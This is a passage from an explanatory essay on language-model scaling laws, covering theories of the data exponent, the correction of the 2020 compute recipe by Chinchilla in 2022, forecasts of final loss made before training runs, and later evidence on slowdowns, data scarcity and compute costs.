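More data lowers the loss because the model learns to use words from further back. With h = 0.88, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much data.

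They measured g and h on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Text | g | h | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

They then trained small Transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within their uncertainties, over all eight data sizes tested on WikiText and up to ten of the first twelve on TinyStories. They adjusted nothing to get this agreement, so it is a harder test than fitting constants to a curve. Measuring g relies on trained models, because nobody can count every possible context directly, but different kinds of model gave consistent values.

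The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to make good use of any context it can detect. Cagnetta and colleagues found support for this assumption in their Transformers but expect it to fail for shallow networks. They tested the theory only on usable contexts of a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once.

On WikiText, the correlation between tokens falls with distance, following one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one after that. Cagnetta and colleagues used the first because their models were still within its range. If the theory holds, the scaling law for data should generally change slope once there is enough text for a model to use longer contexts. Someone could predict this change by studying the text, without training a model past the point where it occurs.

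### A rival explanation

The power law may have nothing to do with rare patterns. Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments with random walks on graphs in which the loss followed a power law although the data contained no obvious one. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, goes further and attributes the laws mainly to the design of language models, with a separate term for each of three causes:

- A model represents each token by a list of numbers, and has to pack many more features into the list than it has entries. The features interfere with one another, which adds a loss proportional to 1/m, where m is the length of the list (the model's width).
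- The layers mostly do similar work and reduce errors by averaging, which adds a loss proportional to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers.
- The function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities makes learning slow down when the right answer is nearly certain. This adds a loss that falls as the cube root of training time.

The number of parameters is about 12m²ℓ. If width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as the cube root of model size, so the first two terms fall as N^(−1/3). Training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the third term falls as D^(−1/3). When a developer balances model size and tokens, the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), and halving it takes 64 times as much compute. Porian and colleagues made one of the more careful measurements, and their exponent of about 0.1 implies a factor of about a thousand, far more than this theory predicts.

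Liu tested the formula on about 200 of the Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered, choosing those with the lowest losses. The fitted exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The width and depth exponents agree with the theory, but the data exponent is about three standard errors below the predicted 1/3. Liu attributes the shortfall to the imperfect match between tokens and training time, and found values close to 1/3 in another family of models whose training time was known.

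Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated the data exponent at 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02, from the same recovered runs. Liu's selection of runs may account for some of the difference, but Liu also used a formula with separate terms for width and depth. Each standard error is valid only if its formula is right.

The two kinds of theory have different implications for extrapolation. If rare patterns set the exponent, a change in the training text could change it. If Liu is right, the text matters much less, and improving the exponent will require new designs. Liu also concludes that none of the three terms will level off at any finite scale. This is the most encouraging theoretical claim for anyone extending the curve, although the total loss still approaches a floor.

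The claim about width assumes that text has far more features than any model can give separate directions. Liu cannot estimate the number of features, and relies on interference having kept falling as predicted in existing models, with no sign of saturation. A model wide enough to give every feature its own direction would have no interference left to remove, but nobody knows how wide that is.

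## The contradiction between the compute and data laws, and its correction in 2022

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of where their power laws would stop holding, but they showed in the same paper that the compute and data laws could not both continue. The compute law came with a recipe for dividing compute between model size and training text. The recipe used so little text that, at some scale, the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data law allowed for a model of any size trained on that much text.

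### Too little text for the predicted loss

Larger models learned more from each token, so in the 2020 experiments it was usually cheaper to lower the loss with a bigger model than with more text. The best split for C PF-days of compute was

N = 1.3 × 10^9 × C^0.73 parameters

D = 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27 tokens

Ten times the compute therefore meant a model 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times as much text.

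The data law gives the lowest loss that a large model can reach with D tokens, however long it trains:

L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

With the recipe's D in this formula, the limit falls as C^−0.0257, because 0.27 × 0.095 is 0.0257. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by 5.7%, while the loss on the compute line falls by 11%. The line starts higher and catches up:

| Compute (PF-days) | Tokens under the recipe | Loss on the compute line | Lowest loss possible with that text |
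|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 3,640 (GPT-3) | 183 billion | 1.76 | 1.72 |
| 100,000 | 448 billion | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 834 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

The last two rows are impossible. The conflict would arise even with an unlimited supply of text, because the recipe leaves most of the available text unused.

Kaplan and colleagues noticed a related problem with overfitting. Their experiments on limited text implied that the amount of text should grow as C^0.54 to limit overfitting, twice the exponent in the compute-efficient recipe. With enough compute, models trained by that recipe would overfit even if no passage was repeated.

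### Solving for the crossing

The two losses are equal when

(3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 = (2,700 / C^0.27)^0.095

where 2,700 is 5.4 × 10^13 divided by 2 × 10^10. Taking natural logarithms gives

0.978 − 0.05000 ln C = 0.751 − 0.02565 ln C

so ln C is 0.227/0.02435, or 9.3, and C is about 11,000 PF-days. The loss there is 1.67 nats, for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters and 250 billion tokens of text. GPT-3 used about a third of that compute.

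Those constants come from the summary tables in the paper's appendix. The main text gives a slightly different formula for the tokens, 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26, which moves the crossing to about 106,000 PF-days and 1.49 nats, or 29 times GPT-3's compute. The crossing is so sensitive because the two lines are nearly parallel, and solving for C means dividing by the small difference between their slopes. Doubling the number of tokens at every amount of compute moves the crossing by a factor of 2^(0.095/0.02435), or about 15.

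The earlier crossing seems better supported. The main text's 4 × 10^10 comes from compute and model size, and repeating that calculation with the appendix's model sizes gives 2.2 × 10^10. But the data law is uncertain too. When Kaplan and colleagues fitted it jointly with model size, they got an exponent of 0.103 instead of 0.095, and those constants put the crossing at about 260,000 PF-days. Their own estimate was 10,000, which they said could be wrong by an order of magnitude in either direction, and that range was, if anything, too narrow. A careful reader in 2020 could have concluded that GPT-3 had almost reached the crossing, or that a model could use 70 times as much compute as GPT-3 before reaching it.

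### A limit on what one pass can teach

In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues found the same conflict in models of small images, and the point where the two laws crossed was again very sensitive to the exponents. They wrote that they had a plausible guess about what would resolve the conflict but did not know for certain.

A model does not learn everything it could from its training text in one pass, so its loss stays above the limit given by the data law. Larger models learn more in that pass, and their training curves run closer to the limit. Henighan and colleagues suggested that the curves would eventually merge with it. After that, a larger model could gain little more from the same text, and the compute line would bend to follow the shallower data line. On this account, the compute line was steep only because training had been inefficient and larger models were still reducing that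 inefficiency.

The blogger nostalgebraist, who had emphasized the inconsistency when the first paper appeared, found this persuasive and explained it by comparing the text to a quarry and the model to the machinery. Better machinery is a good investment while the existing machinery leaves most of the stone behind, but once the machinery removes nearly everything in one pass, only a bigger quarry will help.

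The 2020 recipe stops a training run when the loss is about 10% above the level the same model would reach with unlimited training. If a model gets within 10% of that level in a single pass through its text, its training can't follow this rule, and the reasoning behind the compute law no longer applies.

nostalgebraist thought that GPT-3 was already about there. On a graph by Henighan and colleagues, the training curve of the largest GPT-3 model ran close to the estimated data limit. That limit was a rough guide, since it came from models trained on somewhat different text with half the context length.

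More text would then be the only way forward, and nostalgebraist did not expect there to be much more. GPT-3's training had used about 238 billion distinct tokens, and its largest source, a filtered collection of web pages, held 410 billion, which nostalgebraist treated as nearly all the text available. Large specialised collections, such as computer code, might help only within their own fields, though a reader objected that a site full of code also contains people's arguments about almost everything that software touches. nostalgebraist concluded that scaling on text alone would probably not go far past GPT-3, and that a noticeably smarter successor would also have to learn from images or other kinds of data. The post said that this conclusion depended on the explanation being right and did not refute the idea that scale brings ability.

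The conclusion depended on the recipe being right up to GPT-3's scale and on text being nearly exhausted, and both premises turned out to be wrong.

### Four hundred training runs

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked again how large a model should be, and how much text it should be trained on, for a fixed amount of compute. They trained more than 400 models, most of them with over 500 million parameters, whereas many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million. They worked out the answer in three ways.

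In the first method, they trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths of time, and found the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 amounts of compute. In the second, they fixed nine amounts of compute and varied the model size at each. A model that is too small can't make good use of all the text, and one that is too large sees too little of it, so the loss is lowest at a size in between. The third method used the formula with separate terms for size and text that also produced their estimate of the floor.

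| Method | Exponent for model size | Exponent for text |
|---|---|---|
| Best run at each amount of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bottom of each valley | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 2020 recipe | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Model size and the amount of text should therefore grow in about equal proportion, each by a factor of 3.2 when compute increases tenfold. The second method gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.50 on another collection of web pages and 0.53 and 0.47 on computer code, so the result did not depend much on the type of text.

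They also compared the two rules directly by training a model under each with 10^21 operations, about 12 PF-days. The 2020 rule gave a model of roughly 4.7 billion parameters, and the new rule gave one of about 2.8 billion. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

By the new rule, the large models of the day were far too big for the amount of text they had read:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
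|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The best use of GPT-3's compute would have been a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens. A model of GPT-3's actual size should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, which would have taken more than ten times the compute.

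### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction at full scale by training Chinchilla with the same compute DeepMind had used for Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text, which DeepMind could supply from its collection of over 2 trillion tokens. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of The Pile, a varied collection of books, papers, code and web pages. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that some of this advantage might be false, because Chinchilla's larger training set was more likely to contain the test passages.

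They put more weight on tests where they thought this was less of a risk. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%, and Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four. Chinchilla was trained only on text, with less than twice GPT-3's compute. It also took less compute to run than either of the other models because it was smaller.

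The comparison with Gopher was imperfect because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer and higher numerical precision in part of its training, and because these were the only two comparable runs of that size. The 400 smaller runs are the better evidence for the exponents, and Chinchilla is evidence that the rule still worked at more than a hundred times their compute.

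In a 2022 post on Chinchilla, nostalgebraist wrote that "data, not size, is the currently active constraint", and that making models larger was bringing tiny returns. According to the published formula, 0.25 nats of Gopher's loss came from limited text and only 0.05 from limited size. Even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have had a slightly higher loss than Chinchilla, 1.941 nats against 1.937.

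But Besiroglu and colleagues point out that the post relied on the badly fitted constants. With their corrected constants, the text term for Gopher is 0.13 nats, and a model with about 2.2 trillion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla. That model would need nearly eight times Gopher's compute, so the advice to use more text still holds, but the claim that larger models would bring almost no further improvement was too strong.

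### Where the 2020 recipe went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the learning rate, which researchers normally lower towards the end of a run. In 2020, every run used a schedule of the same length for lowering it. In a short run, or partway through a long one, the loss was therefore measured before the learning rate had come down, and it was higher than it would have been with a schedule matched to the amount of training. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but they did not show that it changes the best split between model size and training text.

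Porian and colleagues tested this by starting from something close to the 2020 set-up and correcting it in stages. These are their exponents for model size on one of their two collections of web text:

| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close to that of 2020 | 0.84 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
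| Constant learning rate, but tuned settings for each size | 0.50 |

The first cause was not counting the last layer's compute, which is most of the total in the smallest models and little of it in the largest. This underestimated the compute that small models used, so the estimated optimal model size was too small at low compute and grew too fast as compute increased.

The second factor was learning-rate warm-up. Every 2020 run raised its learning rate over the first 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At the smallest compute budgets, this warm-up was longer than an entire efficient run should have been. Small models therefore had to train on extra text to complete it, which inflated the amount of text at the low end. As a result, the estimated best amount of text hardly grew with compute, and nearly all the growth was in model size.

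The third cause was that the same optimizer settings do not suit models of every size. With half a million tokens in each batch, efficient small runs got only a few hundred updates. Kaplan and colleagues knew about this problem and corrected for it by calculation, which lowered their exponent from a raw 0.88 to the 0.73 in the recipe. When Porian and colleagues kept the tuned settings but put back the other two mistakes, they got 0.72, almost the same as the recipe's figure.

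The learning-rate schedule made little difference to the split. The experiment in the last row of the table reproduced the 2022 result without lowering the learning rate, although lowering it does improve the loss.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached part of the same answer mostly by simulation. They assumed the Chinchilla formula was true, simulated 20 models covering the range of sizes used in 2020, and counted parameters and compute as in 2020, without the tables that turn tokens into numbers. The simulated data gave an exponent for model size of 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones. In a small real experiment, with models of up to 4.6 million parameters, the exponent was 0.49 with the tables included and 0.74 without them.

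Their simulation assumed a floor on the loss, yet over the 2020 range the simulated losses lay close to a pure power law, with an exponent of about 0.07, compared with the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues measured before their batch-size correction. So even if the Chinchilla formula were exactly true, the 2020 researchers would have seen a nearly straight line.

Pearce and Song attribute the gap mainly to how parameters were counted, combined with the small scale, and do not identify the warm-up problem. Porian and colleagues also found that the counting had a large effect, but it explains less than half of the gap in their experiments. Porian and colleagues' estimate of how much each cause contributed is probably more reliable, because they trained models at roughly the 2020 scale, with about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song used.

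### A larger appetite for text

If the amount of training text grows as C^0.5, the contradiction nearly disappears. The lowest loss possible with that text then falls as C^−0.0475, almost parallel to the compute line's C^−0.050, and with the 2020 constants the two lines would not meet until about 10^37 PF-days. That number is not a literal prediction, because the line would flatten as loss approached its floor, long before then. The conjecture that language has an entropy of 1.7 nats per token also loses its basis, since it rested on where the lines crossed.

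GPT-3's loss fell on the 2020 trend line even though the recommended split between model size and data was wrong, partly because loss changes very little near the best split. On the two versions of the Chinchilla formula, GPT-3's excessive size raised its loss by only 0.02 to 0.04 nats, although the better split would have reached the same loss with about 40% to 60% less compute. Porian and colleagues also found that the 2020 errors nearly cancelled in the loss curve, which lies almost on top of the corrected one.

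Following that advice would have wasted much more compute at larger scales. At a thousand times GPT-3's compute, the old recipe calls for a model with 80 trillion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, the new rule would reach the same loss with about a twentieth of the compute.

The new rule may need correcting in its turn. The Chinchilla formula adds separate terms for size and text, which implies that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found in a set of 404 runs that larger models gain more from it. They propose

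L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

which is the Chinchilla formula when k is 1. Kaplan and colleagues had used a similar outer exponent in 2020. On three runs well beyond the range of their own fit, the new formula was off by 0.7% on average and the Chinchilla formula by 5.2%, but on the other set of runs the two did about equally well far outside the range. Fitted to the same runs, they recommend ratios of text to model size that drift apart until, at the compute of today's largest models, they differ a hundredfold. At Chinchilla's scale, a mistake of that size would cost about 0.06 nats, slightly more than a tenfold increase in compute gains.

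The correction helped the 2020 argument by removing the most specific reason to expect the loss trend to fail soon, but it also meant that scaling would require much more text, which money alone might not supply. A thousandfold increase in compute needs 32 times as much text under the new rule, compared with 6.5 times under the old one. By the new rule, the successor that Branwen imagined, with a thousand times GPT-3's compute, should have about 1.6 trillion parameters and read about 33 trillion tokens, more than a hundred times what GPT-3 read.

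## Whether the trend held at larger scale

GPT-3 is the largest OpenAI model whose loss outsiders can place on the 2020 line. Evidence for bigger models is more scattered, and it bears on step 2 of the argument, that the line will continue over affordable scales. It consists of a few forecasts that developers made before a run and checked afterwards, losses that some companies published in 2026, and comments by laboratory staff on their results. The advance forecasts deserve the most weight because nobody could adjust them to fit the outcome.

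### Forecasts made before the run

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the longest extrapolation. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training set. It reported that the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" but gave no figure for the error.

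According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, the runs on OpenAI's graph span about ten orders of magnitude of compute, so the fit covered roughly six and the forecast extended four beyond the fit. If GPT-4 used 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, as Ord estimates, the largest model in the fit took only about 25 PF-days to train, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

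OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss is good evidence that loss stays predictable over a large increase in compute. It is weaker evidence that the 2020 power law held, because the test text was code and OpenAI gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. The forecasting formula also included a floor on the loss, and one can forecast a flattening curve as accurately as a straight one.

Marin's *About Delphi* reports a smaller test in more detail. Marin, an open research project, fitted a scaling law to training runs of about 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 operations. It then publicly registered a forecast of the final loss for a run of 10^23 operations, about 300 times the largest run in the fit and about a third of GPT-3's compute. The model had 25 billion parameters and was trained on about 600 billion tokens. Its final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

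*Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods of forecasting loss from the same 81 small runs, and their accuracy varied widely. Over the seven larger Delphi runs, Marin's own forecast was off by 0.018 nats on average, while a plain Chinchilla formula was off by 0.149. The latter error is larger than the entire fall of about 0.12 nats that the corrected Chinchilla constants predict from a hundredfold increase in compute at the size of Delphi's largest model. The most accurate method used a general-purpose prediction program to correct the Chinchilla formula. It missed by 0.005 nats at 10^21 operations, 0.006 at 10^22 and 0.032 at 10^23, though that test came after Marin had made its forecast.

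Delphi was also one of the four sets of runs in which Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits can imply very different compute needs. One accurate forecast doesn't remove that ambiguity, but because Marin registered the forecast in advance, Marin can't have tried many curves and kept the one that matched the result.

Marin has since repeated the exercise with a sparse model, which uses only 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters on each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives the preregistered loss as 2.252, and the finished model had a lower loss.

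A pure power law can do much worse than any of these. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted one to the five smallest models in Pythia, an open family of models that all read the same amount of text. It predicted a loss half a nat too low for the 12-billion-parameter model, which is less than nine times the size of the largest model in the fit. Adding a constant cut the average prediction error from 22% to 6% on one version of the training text, and from 22% to 10% on another. Some flattening was to be expected, since only model size was growing. Still, if step 2 means that the line stays literally straight, this result counts against it.

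### How small runs can mislead

A large model can miss its forecast even if the underlying curve hasn't bent, because the forecast is only as good as the small runs behind it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. What mattered most was how thoroughly they tuned the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate:

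| Combinations of settings tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate one |
| 64 | Clearly visible, but poor at extrapolation |
| 256 | Accurate |

Small models are more sensitive to their settings than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Lourie and colleagues also tried six ways of counting parameters and got a reasonable scaling law from each. This is in slight tension with Porian and colleagues' finding that counting explained much of the 2020 error, but they were mostly measuring the best split between model size and amount of text, which is more sensitive to counting than the loss is.

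An apparent slowdown could be the result of a badly fitted trend. If a laboratory tunes its small models poorly, their losses are too high, while the losses of its large models are less affected. A line fitted to those points is too steep, so it predicts too low a loss for the next model. When that model's loss is higher than predicted, returns seem to be slowing, even though the error is in the fit.

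Good tuning doesn't make long extrapolation safe. Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss, and they recommend small experiments mainly for learning how a design behaves as it grows. They tested their extrapolation only up to eight times the size of the largest model in the fit.

### Losses published in 2026

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the small AI company Magic, gives one of the few published sets of losses above GPT-3's scale. It covers one training recipe at four amounts of compute, the largest being 1.6 × 10^24 operations, about five times GPT-3's. Magic measured the loss in bits per byte of text and ran the same tests on two DeepSeek models.

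The table shows how much the loss fell for each tenfold increase in compute, calculated from neighbouring pairs of models:

| Test text | Magic, 1.1 × 10^22 to 1.6 × 10^23 operations | Magic, 1.6 × 10^23 to 1.6 × 10^24 | DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Pro, 2.6 × 10^24 to 9.7 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 7.9% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Research papers | 10.6% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| Worked mathematics problems | 14.0% | 9.2% | 7.7% |

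If loss followed a pure power law, Magic's two figures for each kind of text would be equal, but the second is between a third and a half smaller than the first. A curve approaching a floor would show the same pattern. The DeepSeek models also fit it, although they were trained on nearly the same amount of text (32 and 33 trillion tokens), so almost all the extra compute went into model size. Magic doesn't give the sizes of its own models, and a poor split of compute between model size and training text in the largest run could explain part of the difference between its figures, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

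*Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* defines returns as diminishing only if a model does worse than the known law predicts. These figures do not show whether that happened, because Magic drew its curve through runs that had already finished, and a law with a floor would have predicted a slowdown.

Magic's reported results also suggest that one recipe's curve may not limit a laboratory much. Magic says that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, and that its current recipe is 505 times as efficient as the one it used in late 2024. A fiftyfold reduction in compute is equivalent to more than one and a half orders of magnitude of scaling, and it came from improving the recipe rather than adding compute.

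Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) includes the training curve of a larger run, which trained a sparse model with 35 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that took about 6 × 10^24 operations, or 20 times GPT-3's compute. The loss fell smoothly after a few early spikes. But the curve tracks only one model, so it can't show whether the final loss matched what Microsoft expected from smaller models.

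### The reported slowdown of 2024

The case that the trend had weakened became widely known in November 2024. In *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, Hu and Tong (2024) cited three people who knew of delays and disappointing results at the big laboratories trying to outdo GPT-4, then nearly two years old. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year to found Safe Superintelligence, told the reporters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He called the 2010s the age of scaling and said that "everyone is looking for the next thing".

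Sutskever had been one of the earliest believers in scale, so people took the remark seriously. He gave no measurements with it, and his new company was working on an alternative. A year later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that he expected another age of research from 2026.

Other reports concerned Orion, OpenAI's next large model. According to Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, employees thought it was better than its predecessor at language tasks but perhaps not at coding. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Fortune (2025) described it as the last model OpenAI would build with the old pretraining method. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) listed that method's problems as enormous costs, dwindling good data and diminishing returns.

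None of these accounts includes a loss figure. They cover coding, prices, delays and how impressed people were, and a model can disappoint on all of those even if its loss matches the forecast exactly. If GPT-4's training text resembled Chinchilla's, the corrected Chinchilla constants imply that a compute-optimal model with ten times GPT-4's compute would have a loss only about 0.03 nats, or 1.5%, lower. Anyone who expected a leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 expected far more than the fitted curves implied.

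The notes titled *GPT 4.5* conflate the loss trend with the model's cost and reception. They call the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws", mainly because it was expensive to run and attracted little interest, but they also quote OpenAI staff as saying that the test loss was predictable.

### What the laboratories answered

In an interview reported by The Decoder, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called GPT-4.5 "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm" and said it matched the company's projections for the next order of magnitude. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, extrapolated from earlier models and judged GPT-4.5 to be on or above the trend for ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. However, tmychow compared performance rather than loss, and OpenAI published no loss forecast for outsiders to check.

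In a recorded discussion, members of the team that trained GPT-4.5 treated predictable test loss as one of the defining features of the GPT series. They still considered OpenAI's internal code the best text to measure it on. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of the discussion, one of them expected scaling laws to continue, probably for a long time.

OpenAI's team also made changes during the run, and some helped more than expected. Because the engineers could intervene when progress looked bad, a final loss close to the forecast would be weaker evidence that the trend held than GPT-4's final loss seemed to be. This may not matter much, since large runs always have bugs to fix, but it would help to know what the forecast was and when OpenAI made it.

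Epoch AI estimates that the next model, GPT-5, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and attributes this to the returns OpenAI could get from later stages of training. Scaling up those stages on a very large model takes time, experiments and specially prepared data, and OpenAI was in a hurry because competitors such as Anthropic were ahead at coding. Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably not repeat this reduction. When it announced GPT-4.5, OpenAI had said that pretraining and training for reasoning would complement each other.

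Microsoft AI and Magic made similar statements in 2026. Microsoft AI based its pretraining work on a "ladder" of models of increasing size, and adopted a change only after testing it at several sizes, because the benefits of new designs and datasets often shrink with scale. Magic named pretraining as one of the ingredients it thinks are sufficient to automate AI research, and said it would keep scaling. Both companies were describing their own products, but unlike OpenAI, they published some of their models' losses.

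Outsiders can't measure the leading models' loss themselves. As Microsoft AI notes, most companies' interfaces don't give access to the probabilities needed to calculate it. The models on sale have also gone through further training, and the pretrained versions of Claude, Gemini and recent GPT models are not available. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, compute and data, citing competition and safety. Outsiders also don't know how many large runs missed their forecasts and never became products. It is therefore equally possible that the largest models' loss has been worse than expected or that it has followed a flattening curve very closely.

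### Running short of text

The people who trained GPT-4.5 said that compute had been the main limit up to GPT-4, and that for some kinds of data the limit was now the data. Hu and Tong had reported in 2024 that AI models had used up the easily accessible text. Microsoft AI's inventory is more precise, at least for one company:

| Kind of text | Unique tokens (trillions) | Average passes in training |
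|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 2.22 |
| Science and technology | 2.2 | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 1.65 |
| Other PDFs | 2.7 | 0.53 |
| Other web text | 8.1 | 0.55 |
| Other text in various languages | 8.1 | 0.06 |

Microsoft had 29 trillion unique tokens in total, almost as many as the 30 trillion used in the run. Yet it left out nearly half of the ordinary web text and used the mathematical text more than five times. Developers run short of the text they most want well before they run out of text in general. Microsoft also excludes many sources, so other companies may have more.

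At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, one pass through all 29 trillion tokens would be the right amount of data for a training run of about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, half of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Sparse models need more text for the same compute. Microsoft AI puts the efficient ratio for its design near 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, which lowers the figure to between 3 and 5 × 10^25 operations.

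Training on the same text more than once makes a limited supply last longer. Compute-optimal text grows as the square root of compute, so if a repeated token were worth as much as a new one, five passes would be enough for 25 times the compute, or two more years of fivefold annual growth. In small experiments with a twenty-fifth of the ideal amount of text, the lowest loss came from a model five times the usual size trained for five passes. Those runs used only about 10^19 operations, far too few to settle what happens at the frontier. Microsoft AI limited each dataset to at most eight passes to guard against overfitting.

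A collection of text can also contain hidden repetition, as Microsoft AI found when it compared two training mixtures, one rich in science and the other about half code. In small runs, the science-rich mixture did better on a held-out science test. The company then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture for about 20 trillion tokens. The science-rich mixture led at first, but the loss curves crossed midway through training, and the code-heavy mixture finished with the lower loss on science.

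Anyone forecasting from the small runs would have picked the wrong data mixture for the larger models. Microsoft AI suspects the cause was two sources of good scientific writing that contained many near-duplicates and made up 11.8% of the science-rich mixture but only 0.3% of the other. The smaller models were still learning from these sources, while the larger ones had probably exhausted what was new in them.

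Liu is less worried about the quantity of text, because on that theory more training steps can keep lowering the loss as long as the text is good and varied enough to indicate how the model should adjust. If the rare-pattern theories are right, a model can't learn a fact that its text doesn't contain, however many steps it trains for. The Microsoft result fits either view, since near-duplicates lack both variety and new facts.

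Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text written by models. tmychow lists it among the techniques that made the smaller models of mid-2024 as good as larger ones. Microsoft AI used none in pretraining and tried to remove it from the web pages it trained on, arguing that abilities copied from another model are less robust and harder to steer. A more basic problem is that a model that perfectly imitated another model's writing would have the same probabilities, mistakes included, and so the same loss on human text. To get below that loss, developers have to add information, for example by discarding answers that fail a check.

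OpenAI's team hoped to make models learn more from each token through many improvements of 10% or 20%. Ten improvements of 15% would together be equivalent to having about four times as much text. No published scaling law predicts how quickly researchers will find such improvements.

### Chips, power and money

GPT-4.5 needed more computing power than OpenAI had in any one cluster, so the company trained it across several. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the next tenfold increase would require much better handling of hardware faults. The team thought a training run on ten million chips would probably happen eventually, though with parts of the system working semi-independently. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, ten million current chips would draw 20 gigawatts, about the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. Hu and Tong reported that power shortages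 were already hindering training runs in 2024.

Magic's largest run cost about $4 million. At the same price per operation, a run with Grok 4's estimated compute would cost roughly $1.2 billion. A run with a thousand times that compute would cost $1.2 trillion, roughly the total that Epoch AI expects the largest cloud companies to invest in 2027. At fivefold annual growth in compute, a run that large would be a little over four years away. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, it would cost about $220 billion by then. These estimates exclude experiments, which Lourie and colleagues say now cost more than the final training run.

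A company's decision not to spend $220 billion doesn't show what loss it would have reached. Showing that the curve had bent would require a completed, well-tuned run on plenty of fresh text, with a loss clearly above a forecast that already allowed for a floor on the loss. No published run meets these conditions. GPT-5's smaller budget isn't evidence of a bend either, because OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its product.

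A laboratory that can afford the chips but has to repeat its best data will measure a flatter loss curve, even if the curve for fresh text is unchanged. It would be hard to tell from the loss alone whether the model had stopped learning efficiently or had too little new text to train on.

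## Whether lower loss means greater ability

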